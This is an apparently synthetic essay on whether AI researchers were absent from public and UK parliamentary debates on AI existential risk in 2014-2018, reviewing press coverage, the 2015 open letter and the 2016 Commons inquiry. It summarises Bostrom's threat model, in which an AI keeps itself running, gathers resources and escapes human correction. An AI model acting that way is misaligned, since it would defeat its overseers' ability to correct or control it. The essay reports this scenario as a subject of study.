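# AI researchers in public and government debates on AI existential risk: their absence in 2014–2018 and the case for including them in policymaking

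## The claim that AI researchers were missing

In the mid-2010s, some well-known scientists, entrepreneurs and philosophers warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day end humanity, and parliaments and governments began to write about the possibility. Most of those who gave these warnings did not work on AI. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos wrote a paper about this, which the journal *Technology Analysis & Strategic Management* received in February 2017 and published online in September 2018.

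In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) examined how AI came to be portrayed as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos compiled a chronology of prestigious people's statements to the press and policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and traced the influence of the statements on the documents. Galanos judged that the speakers had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI, and that the debates showed an "overall absence of experts". The paper recommends that governments include AI experts when they make policy on AI. It also recommends that scholars study the networks among the prestigious commentators, the origins and purposes of the new institutes for studying the future and its risks, and the long-run effect of both on AI research.

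A later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), makes a narrower and more precise claim than "overall absence". Galanos compared a House of Commons committee report, a study for the European Parliament and a White House report, all from October 2016. Galanos wrote that their drafters had consulted AI specialists only minimally and that the texts showed the influence of public commentators with little or no expertise in AI. By 2018 this was changing, and Galanos names a House of Lords committee and a European expert group as bodies that heard from more specialists.

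It is harder to show that celebrities influenced governments than to show whom governments consulted. Governments might have taken up AI in 2016 without any celebrity's help, because the technology had begun to work. In a 2017 comparison of the three documents, which Galanos cites in the thesis, Cath and colleagues thought that the drafters had probably worked independently and that the timing reflected the field's resurgence. Galanos suspected some hidden common cause. A warning that came before a report is consistent with either explanation.

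Three terms recur in the debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, whereas Galanos's thesis describes an exact artificial replica of an intelligent human, which would be much harder to achieve. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the three ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that AGI might set off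 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI until the result is superintelligent, and he thought existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome. Nobody had built AGI when Bostrom wrote, so it is hard to say who the experts on it were.

### Contributory, interactional and expanding expertise

Galanos took the paper's theory from the sociology of expertise, particularly the work of Harry Collins and Robert Evans. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) started from the problem that politicians have to decide faster than scientists can agree. Governments therefore need a way to tell whose technical opinion deserves weight while the specialists still disagree. Collins and Evans proposed judging people by their experience in the relevant work and giving little weight to certificates.

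Collins and Evans use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had it in AI when they trained the neural network that drew wide attention in 2012 for its success at recognising images. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do its work. A review of their book in *American Scientist* gives Collins as the model case, a sociologist who spent years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. Reading does not normally produce interactional expertise. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, holds that people acquire expertise by socialisation within expert communities, which means long conversation with the people who do the work.

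Galanos is a fair example of interactional expertise in AI. The university profile *Dr Vassilis Galanos* lists a first degree in librarianship and information systems and a doctorate in science and technology studies. For the doctoral thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK. Someone with that background can follow an argument about neural networks and ask sensible questions of the people who train them.

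Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no more authority than the general public on technical questions outside their own specialisms. They reason that people at the centre of a dispute keep meeting counter-arguments and stay unsure for a long time, while outsiders get a condensed version and become certain sooner. A distinguished physicist with a strong view of machine learning may have formed it from such a condensed version.

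Under the theory, people whom governments tend to overlook can also count as experts. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists advised the local sheep farmers but were reluctant to learn from them. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on the fells, both of which were relevant to the contamination. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were specialists without certificates, whose knowledge belonged in the technical discussion. The farmers' rights as owners of the sheep were a separate matter, since London financiers who bought the farms the week before the accident would have acquired those rights without the expertise.

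Galanos adds the concept of the "expanding expert", a person with real standing in one field who speaks with authority on another. Collins and Evans had mostly studied the relation between specialists and laypeople. Galanos wanted a term for scientists whose prestige carries over to a new subject without the knowledge behind it. Galanos was still lecturing on "expanding expertise" in September 2026.

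The label describes where a speaker's authority comes from. A speaker it applies to may still be right, and may even be well informed, since an outsider can learn a good deal by working closely with insiders. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos described the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as having little or no knowledge of AI programming. Knowledge of programming is a stricter test than the one Collins and Evans proposed, because interactional expertise requires no programming. Collins and Evans also allow for "referred expertise", the general understanding of technical work that a person gains by doing it in one field and can use when managing another. Referred expertise is probably the best defence of a physicist or an engineering executive who comments on AI, though Collins and Evans warn against taking it at face value.

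### What "absence" can mean

AI researchers can be missing from a public debate in several ways. They may not set the agenda, because someone else makes the subject news and politicians respond. They may not give evidence, which in a parliamentary inquiry can be oral (testimony in person) or written (a submission sent to the committee). Or they may not help write the resulting document, which clerks, officials or hired consultants draft. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a committee might open an inquiry because of a headline and leave the report to its clerks, but still question thirty computer scientists.

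The differences matter because the remedies differ. More witnesses will not help if the drafters ignore them, and a computer scientist among the drafters comes too late to change the subject of the inquiry. For any official document on AI from 2014 to 2018, then, there are four things to find out:

1. Who raised the issue?
2. Who gave evidence?
3. Who wrote the text?
4. What did the text say about existential risk?

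Galanos's claim of influence depends on what the document says about existential risk. If the drafters left the risk out, or mentioned it only to set it aside, the warnings had little effect on that document, whoever took part in the discussions. If they adopted the language of the warnings, the case for influence is much stronger.

AI researchers may also have been absent by choice. The specialists Galanos interviewed for the thesis admitted that people like them had little part in policymaking, but they showed little desire to take one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that serious scientists avoid speculative predictions to protect their credibility. Neither source is conclusive, because Galanos's sample was small and British and LeCun was speaking off the cuff on social media. Still, inviting more researchers to advise government will fix the problem only if they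 were absent because they had not been asked.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Answering these questions requires a definition of "AI researcher". Here, the term means someone whose main work at the time in question is building or studying AI systems, whether in a university, company or public body. This includes theorists and people who test systems that others have built. Galanos's thesis uses a narrower category, the "technical AI specialist" who codes, programs and calibrates the software day to day. Researchers count under the broader definition whoever employs them, though their employer may greatly affect how much weight their testimony deserves.

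Any such line is open to dispute. Galanos concedes in the thesis that no one can tell who has the right to judge AI, because the field's founders defined it so broadly. Officials who buy AI systems have run into the same difficulty. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), which draws on conversations with several governments, asks who verifies that an AI expert has enough expertise, and predicts that some body will eventually have to certify these experts. A rule based on a person's main work is at least one that anyone can check against job titles and publications.

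Max Tegmark's case shows why the rule needs a date. In April 2014 he signed a newspaper article on the dangers of AI with Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists Tegmark, Hawking and Wilczek as physicists and Russell as the AI expert. That is correct for 2014, when Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology. He later moved into machine learning research and counts as an AI researcher from then on. Treating him as one in 2014 would overstate the presence of AI researchers in the early debate. Russell clearly counts, so this much-noticed early warning had one AI researcher among its four authors.

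Bostrom is harder to classify. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had written a whole book about AI, which is surely study of some kind. But the book is about machines that did not exist, and Bostrom neither built working systems nor examined them as a main occupation, so Bostrom does not count as an AI researcher under the rule. This classification does not judge the book's arguments. Few people had thought longer about what a superintelligence might do, and a good philosopher in regular contact with AI researchers could well have interactional expertise. Galanos was more critical, arguing in the talk *AI hype and experts* (2019) that the book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise". This criticism concerns Bostrom's evidence and would apply equally if a computer scientist had written the book.

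### Why include them, and the main objection

In the abstract, few people oppose including experts, but testing that advice requires a claim about what the experts would improve. Three such claims are worth separating.

One reason to include researchers is that they correct technical errors. LeCun gave a small example in a 2015 interview, objecting to the common description of neural networks as working "just like the brain". LeCun said they take some inspiration from biology but are very far from what a brain does. A legislator who believed that description might badly misjudge what the systems could do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues more broadly that policymakers often lack the information to see where they need to intervene and to judge whether a given policy would work, and that technical analysis can supply some of it. One could test whether researchers correct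 errors by finding a mistaken statement in evidence or in a draft and checking whether it was still there after a researcher got involved.

Another claim is that researchers weigh the risks more accurately. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough" gives this some theoretical support. It holds that people who produce technical knowledge know its weak points and are less sure of it than people who are committed to a technology but did not build it. Galanos uses the idea in the thesis to justify listening to practitioners, but warns against taking it at face value. That warning seems right, because AI researchers disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Both have contributory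 expertise in computing, yet at least one of them is badly wrong. The same survey of AI experts found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments raises concern, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read them. Either way, "AI expert" looks too broad a category for identifying who judges the risks well. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so a fair test would have to use nearer predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year.

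The remaining claim is that researchers let governments check what companies say. Firms that build AI know more about it than the officials who buy or regulate it, and officials without technical help must take much of what the firms say on trust. *AI Procurement Checklists* describes governments that needed more experts and needed to involve them early enough to influence what was bought. However, many AI researchers work for these companies, so the benefit depends on having researchers who are free to contradict the firm under scrutiny. Evidence of the benefit would be a case where a public body's own staff caught a flaw or an inflated claim that the company had missed or kept quiet about.

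One objection is that skill in building AI is not skill in forecasting it or judging its effects on society. Fisher and Severini argue at length that disagreement over whether AGI will transform society depends on questions no one can answer by training a neural network: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technical progress follows in the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but holds that each new technology takes over from the last on a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. This is a claim about the history of technology, which a programmer is not especially better placed to assess than a historian. Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has said that optimists and pessimists about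 AI differ more in disposition and mood than on technical points, and attributed some of his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Judging a risk also requires weighing its probability against the harm it could do. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) starts from a rule of safety work that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a society tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a hundred people, it accepts an expected loss of a tenth of a life. For an accident that would kill a hundred million, the same expected loss corresponds to a chance of one in a billion. A researcher who calls the danger from AI "very unlikely" may therefore be right and still have given no reason to ignore it. Price found well-qualified commentators neglecting this rule in the debate about AI,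 and technical training does not obviously prevent the mistake.

The theory that Galanos borrowed from Collins and Evans has the same difficulty. They point out that a government has to decide which fields are relevant before it can identify the experts in them, and they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose. The choice is fairly easy when the question is how radioactive caesium spreads through grassland, but it is harder for human extinction through AI, where the candidates include machine learning, computer security, economics and the history of technology, and none of them has a settled method for the question. In Galanos's terms, a machine-learning researcher who makes claims about the future of civilisation is also an expanding expert.

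The usual reply is that technical knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, grants that AI policy needs some AI expertise but warns that technologists leading it alone will have blind spots. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) argues that legislators can rely on experts but need some minimal understanding of AI themselves, and that committees should mix technical and non-technical members. The Cumbrian case suggests why. According to Collins and Evans, two groups of specialists can combine their knowledge if just one of them learns to talk competently with the other, and that group must then take responsibility for combining it. In a ministry or a parliament, this would fall to officials with interactional expertise in AI. Without them, a researcher's evidence may be filed but not used.

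The objection weakens the claim that AI researchers weigh existential risk better than others do, but it hardly affects the case for having them correct errors or check a company's figures. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that questions about computing resources and the limits of current methods are technical, and that the public has good reason to defer on them. Even on forecasting, the objection may weaken as AI advances. Bostrom argued in 2009 that detailed knowledge of existing AI could not reveal much for certain about an AGI that was still hypothetical. That argument is strongest when existing AI is far from AGI, because the people who build and test AI systems can tell a government more about AGI as those systems get closer to it.

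## The press warnings of 2014 and 2015

The best-known warnings came within nine months, from May 2014 to January 2015. The earliest was the article signed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran it on 1 May 2014, while *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI, was in cinemas. The four started with near-term dangers, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and then turned to the far future. They argued that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles to compute better than those in a human brain. They then discussed the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good had published in 1965, and concluded that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

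They also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, according to a notice on the university's philosophy website (Moss, 2014). The newspaper left this out of its notes on the authors.

Those notes, at the foot of the article, identified Russell as a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, but the headline and photograph featured only Hawking. Ten days later Robohub, a robotics website, shared the article as *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (2014). In October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* called it "his essay", referring to Hawking. Readers could easily have missed that an AI researcher had signed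 it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, with a much fuller argument. Bostrom held that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, a capable machine has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it succeed. Nobody knows how to write human values into a machine precisely, so its goals would probably differ from ours somewhere. If an intelligence explosion then put the machine far ahead of everyone else, nobody could correct the mistake, and people might die as a side effect of the machine pursuing other goals.

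In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, corrected two common misreadings of this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The first was that he and Bostrom thought human-level AI was close. They expected it later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to start safety research early because it might take decades. The second was that they expected a machine to "wake up" and turn malicious. Muehlhauser cited Russell for two of the argument's main steps, the difficulty of pinning down human values and the machine's incentive to acquire resources, so a leading AI researcher supported at least part of Bostrom's argument. Muehlhauser also admitted that these steps alone do not establish a serious threat, because the safety problem might look easier after more research, or countries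 might cooperate in time, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had already called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" on Twitter when he spoke at the centenary of MIT's aerospace department on 24 October 2014 (MIT News, *AeroAstro turns 100*). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that, when an audience member asked about AI, Musk called it perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Scripps News' *Elon Musk On AI* quotes him at greater length, including his reference to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* also reports his call for national and possibly international regulation, which most people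 have forgotten. He repeated that call to American state governors in 2017. None of the other famous warnings of these months included a comparable request to governments.

Hawking's own best-known sentence on AI dates from 2 December 2014. The BBC had asked him about his new speech software, which used a simple form of machine learning to predict his next word. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while humans evolved slowly. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* mentioned that machine-learning experts from SwiftKey had helped build the software, but did not quote any of them on the danger. For a second opinion it quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who only partly disagreed with Hawking. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge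 "for a decently long time", but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

At the end of January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he too was concerned about superintelligence, though he expected the trouble to come only some decades after machines had begun to take over many jobs. Gates knew more about computing than Hawking or Musk did, and the writer Ramez Naam had regularly briefed him at Microsoft on progress in search. But in a May 2015 post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Naam wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the three was an AI researcher or had worked substantially with AI.

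The famous speakers were a physicist, two businessmen and a philosopher. Russell, an AI researcher, was the exception, but he did not appear in the headlines. Musk and Hawking were each answering a question at an event or interview about something else. Neither gave much of an argument, and readers who wanted one had to go to Bostrom's book or to Russell.

### Whom the newspapers quoted

Many people have complained about who dominated the coverage, but few have measured it. For a University of Nottingham blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for articles that contained "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". This found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, too many to read for the post, so Nerlich concentrated on about 200 from British newspapers between 2007 and 2023.

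Most of the names that recur are those of people outside AI research. Bostrom appears from 2007 onwards. The cosmologist Martin Rees becomes prominent in 2012, when he, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Musk appears more often from 2015. That January the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt pointed out in *The Guardian* that even quite stupid programs could be an existential risk if they ran on a large enough scale, as viruses do in nature. Nerlich thought his was "a lone voice" in an increasingly alarmist discussion. Geoffrey Hinton does not appear in Nerlich's account until 2023.

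Nerlich's analysis fits Galanos's account, but it is a reading of selected articles and does not count the people quoted. The search terms also favour speakers who use the phrase "existential risk", as Bostrom and Rees do. They would have missed an article in which a computer scientist dismissed killer robots without using the phrase. Nerlich overlooks the January 2015 open letter on AI research, which did not contain the phrase, and dates a different letter, on autonomous weapons, to the start of that year, although it came out in the summer.

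In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a December 2018 study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen counted the sources in eight months of reporting on AI by six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 33 per cent of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government, which puts academics at around 17 per cent and government at five or six. Others made up the remaining two-fifths or so. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, and 12 per cent mentioned Musk.

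These figures cover all reporting on AI, including articles about running shoes and sex robots, and they come from the end of the period, so they cannot show who spoke about extinction in 2014. They also don't give a share for AI researchers, because "academia" includes lawyers and philosophers, and some company executives, such as Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, are also researchers. Musk's 12 per cent is high for one person, but some of those articles may have been about Tesla's cars. The study does show that by 2018 reporters writing about AI were much more likely to quote a company than a university.

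### The open letter of January 2015

AI researchers did make one large public intervention during these months, which began with a private meeting. About 70 researchers gathered in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015 and spent three days discussing AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer organisation that worked on existential risks and whose leaders included Tegmark, hosted the meeting. It invited no reporters so that the researchers would speak candidly, and afterwards it would not release a full list of attendees.

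On 11 January the institute published an open letter. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the signatories that day. They included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Thousands more people signed later. Researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, fill most of the first 35 places on the list of prominent signatories that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. At the end of the year the profession's *AI Magazine* reprinted the text as a letter to the editor from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

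The letter is mild. Its signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would probably grow. They recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of useful research and had a section on the fears about superintelligence.

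The press made the letter sound more dramatic. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* opened with Hawking and Musk, named no AI researcher, and repeated Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race. Its summary of the letter was otherwise fair, but the headline was wrong because the signatories had asked for more research and had not promised to restrain any. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published by the technology news site CNET, Statt (2015) credited AI experts but described the letter as a pledge to keep the field from growing "beyond humanity's control". Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, mentioned employees of Google and DeepMind below the headline, next to a picture that combined Hawking with the film *I, Robot*. Even a sober report, *Scientists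 urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), named Hawking, Tallinn and Musk before the universities and companies.

Some of the people behind the letter were dismayed by the press coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped write the letter, said that one of its purposes had been to calm the public. He said the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which he thought one could worry about but was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that follow a broad instruction in a way nobody foresaw, such as a lender's software that breaks the law by digging too far into an applicant's private data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively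 about superintelligence.

The reporters had grounds for the connection, however. An organisation concerned with human survival had drafted the letter, and within days Musk gave the organisation $10 million for research, while talking about scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. *Popular Science*, which had criticised other journalists for scaremongering, had to add an update conceding that it had underplayed the organisation's interest in superintelligence.

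The letter shows that AI researchers were not entirely absent from public discussion, but a signature on it is weak evidence that the signer feared extinction. LeCun signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who was publicly sceptical of the danger at the time and debated it with Russell and Allan Dafoe the following year. Etzioni objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", as if a clever machine must also have a will of its own. Both men could consistently support research into making AI do what people want while regarding the end of humanity as a fantasy.

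A list that the blogger Scott Alexander compiled in May 2015, partly in reply to Naam, who had quoted only sceptics, is better evidence of concern. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised the list for the Future of Life Institute and quoted its criteria. Alexander included only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who worked on AI and had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a coming leap in machine intelligence. He found about a dozen living researchers who met these criteria, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). The list shows that a journalist looking for a worried AI researcher could have found one, but it does not show how common such worry was, because Alexander set out to find researchers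 who were worried.

Alexander thought the two camps hardly differed in practice. The sceptics held that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be foolish, and the worried researchers agreed on both points. Both camps also thought a few bright people should start on the safety problem. Krakovna found this agreement encouraging, though it would have been hard to turn into a headline.

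### Why few researchers sounded the alarm

Researchers had discussed these fears among themselves before Hawking or Musk took them up. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Dietterich, Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who later led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. The chairs chose the place partly for that association, though they saw a large difference between the biologists, who had faced sudden progress, and AI researchers, who were openly disappointed by the pace of their field.

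In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood. The group that dealt with these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to nearer problems. Researchers who played down the public alarm five years later were doing much as the panel had advised.

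Not everyone on the panel was so relaxed. Panel member David McAllester is also on Alexander's list. In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist, but reported that five years on "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machines that could at last see and hear. There was still no consensus on what to do about it. Horvitz built on the panel to establish a continuing programme at Stanford, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes.

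In early 2015 most of the researchers whom reporters did quote thought the danger remote. Michael Littman of Brown University called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy us "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). He argued, in part, that for many problems that seem to require intelligence, every known method needs explosively more work as the problem grows, so even a large increase in computing power may bring only a small improvement. Selman made a similar point about machines that improve themselves, and added that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood this obstacle better than newcomers did. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, LeCun said that human-level AI was so hard to build that superintelligence was not a question for the foreseeable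 future. Researchers who believed this had no reason to contact journalists about extinction except to deny the risk.

Some researchers also feared that the warnings would harm the field. Bengio, who later became one of the best-known people to warn of the danger, told the same magazine in March 2015 that his colleagues were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public and might drive away investors and students. He also worried about violence, because people who believed in an extreme danger to humanity "might take people like us as targets". An April 2015 article in TechCrunch, *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, accused Musk, Hawking, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak of "poisoning the well".

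Eden (2016) recorded in *The Singularity Controversy* that an American think-tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and argued that such attacks made the whole debate look illegitimate. A researcher seeking a grant could see the risk of joining that debate. Russell said at the time that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue seriously. He had a stake in the debate and was describing private conversations, but his account fits with what LeCun said in 2018 about scientists guarding their credibility.

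Reporters' habits made the imbalance worse. *Popular Science* criticized them for reading the letter online, interviewing none of the people who wrote it, and pasting in an old quotation from Musk or Hawking. Hawking's remark about the end of the human race was easier to quote than Selman's point about scaling, which takes a paragraph to explain. The institute also contributed by keeping reporters away from Puerto Rico, where they could have met dozens of researchers in one weekend.

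Another letter suggests that researchers' wariness of the press was not the main reason for their absence from the debate. In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as The Conversation's *Open letter* reported. They asked governments to restrict a use of their own technology, alongside Musk and Hawking and in front of the same press. These weapons seemed close and the remedy was clear. Most of the field did not yet see extinction risk that way, so more invitations from newspapers would probably have produced more scepticism than warnings.

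## Two inquiries in the British Parliament, 2016 to 2018

The British Parliament held two inquiries into AI in the years after the press warnings. The Science and Technology Committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber, examined robotics and AI in 2016. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017, which reported in April 2018. These committees make recommendations to the government and keep unusually full records of who gave evidence and what they said, so the records are a good test of the claim that AI researchers were absent.

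### The Commons inquiry

Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, brought up Musk in the first question of the inquiry's first hearing, on 24 May 2016. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), she contrasted his remark about the demon with the view that general AI is still decades away, and asked what it was realistic to expect. Later she cited an article by "Stephen Hawking and other scientists" that had called AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. This was evidently the article in The Independent that Russell had co-signed, though Blackwood did not name him.

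The MPs therefore first asked about the subject in terms that came from people outside AI research. Those people may not have caused the inquiry, though. Blackwood introduced the topic as one of the government's "eight great technologies", fields that ministers had picked for support. Most of the 82 questions that day were about jobs, skills, investment, driverless cars and weapons. Roughly a dozen dealt with general AI or with machines escaping human control.

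Six people testified. Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London, represented the AAAI. Nick Jennings represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning and had until recently been a chief scientific adviser in government. They appeared with Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson, who chaired the umbrella body for Britain's public research funders. The committee then heard Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that works on the law of weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Muggleton and Jennings were clearly AI researchers, while Buckingham, a roboticist, is a borderline case.

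Jennings told the MPs that narrow AI was already in everyday use, in phones and on Facebook, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI might get out of control, even in the medium term, like the weapons system in the film. Buckingham thought it unwise to assume that life would not change greatly over a very long time, but warned that science fiction would distract the committee from jobs and growth. Jennings replied that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because nobody knew how to get from existing technology to such AI. When Stringer pressed the point, Nelson said only that the future was hard to predict. Stringer said, "But you're not ruling it out," and Nelson answered that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. After another MP asked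 about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, Blackwood drew the discussion back from what she called "the apocalyptic abyss" and thanked the witnesses.

Cotton-Barratt gave a rather different answer about timing, citing several surveys of people who work on AI about when it would reach human level in almost all fields. He said the average expert gave this an even chance of happening by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of happening in the 2020s. He allowed that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but said that they knew the technology better than outsiders did and that the committee should take their judgment seriously.

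The two AI researchers, Muggleton and Jennings, gave their own opinion that general AI was very remote. The witness from an institute devoted to existential risk reported surveys of AI researchers, who as a group gave dates within the likely lifetimes of many people in the room. Muggleton and Jennings had finished their evidence by then, so the MPs did not ask them about the surveys at that hearing. If the committee had heard only from these two researchers, it would have had a misleading impression of what the field as a whole thought.

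The witnesses were closer to agreement on what to do next. Jim Dowd, also a Labour MP, asked how anyone could be sure that a system that learns is learning what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers could prove what a fixed piece of software would and would not do, if they were willing to pay for it, but that no one knew how to do this in general for software that adapts. Muggleton said that a program that had recently beaten a champion at the board game Go could not explain its moves, and that only the human player could say what had happened. Cotton-Barratt agreed with Muggleton that researchers should work on making such systems understandable. He said it would be too early to study the safety of versions of most technologies that did not yet exist, but that the possible effects of AI were large enough to justify an early start. He advised legislators to write near-term rules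 that would still work if the systems became much more capable, and not to try to settle the long-term questions.

The Future of Humanity Institute also sent the committee written evidence, jointly with CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. So the institutes that worked on existential risk submitted both written and oral evidence, as the AAAI did. The Future of Life Institute had accepted Musk's $10 million the year before, which connects him to the evidence, but only weakly.

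The committee published its report on 12 October 2016. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence later summarised it in *AI in the UK* (2018). According to that summary, the MPs wanted more emphasis on digital skills and thought it too soon to set specific regulations for AI. They also recommended a standing commission to examine the implications of AI and establish principles for its development and use. Such a commission could have looked at existential risk, but nothing in the summary suggests that the MPs had extinction in mind.

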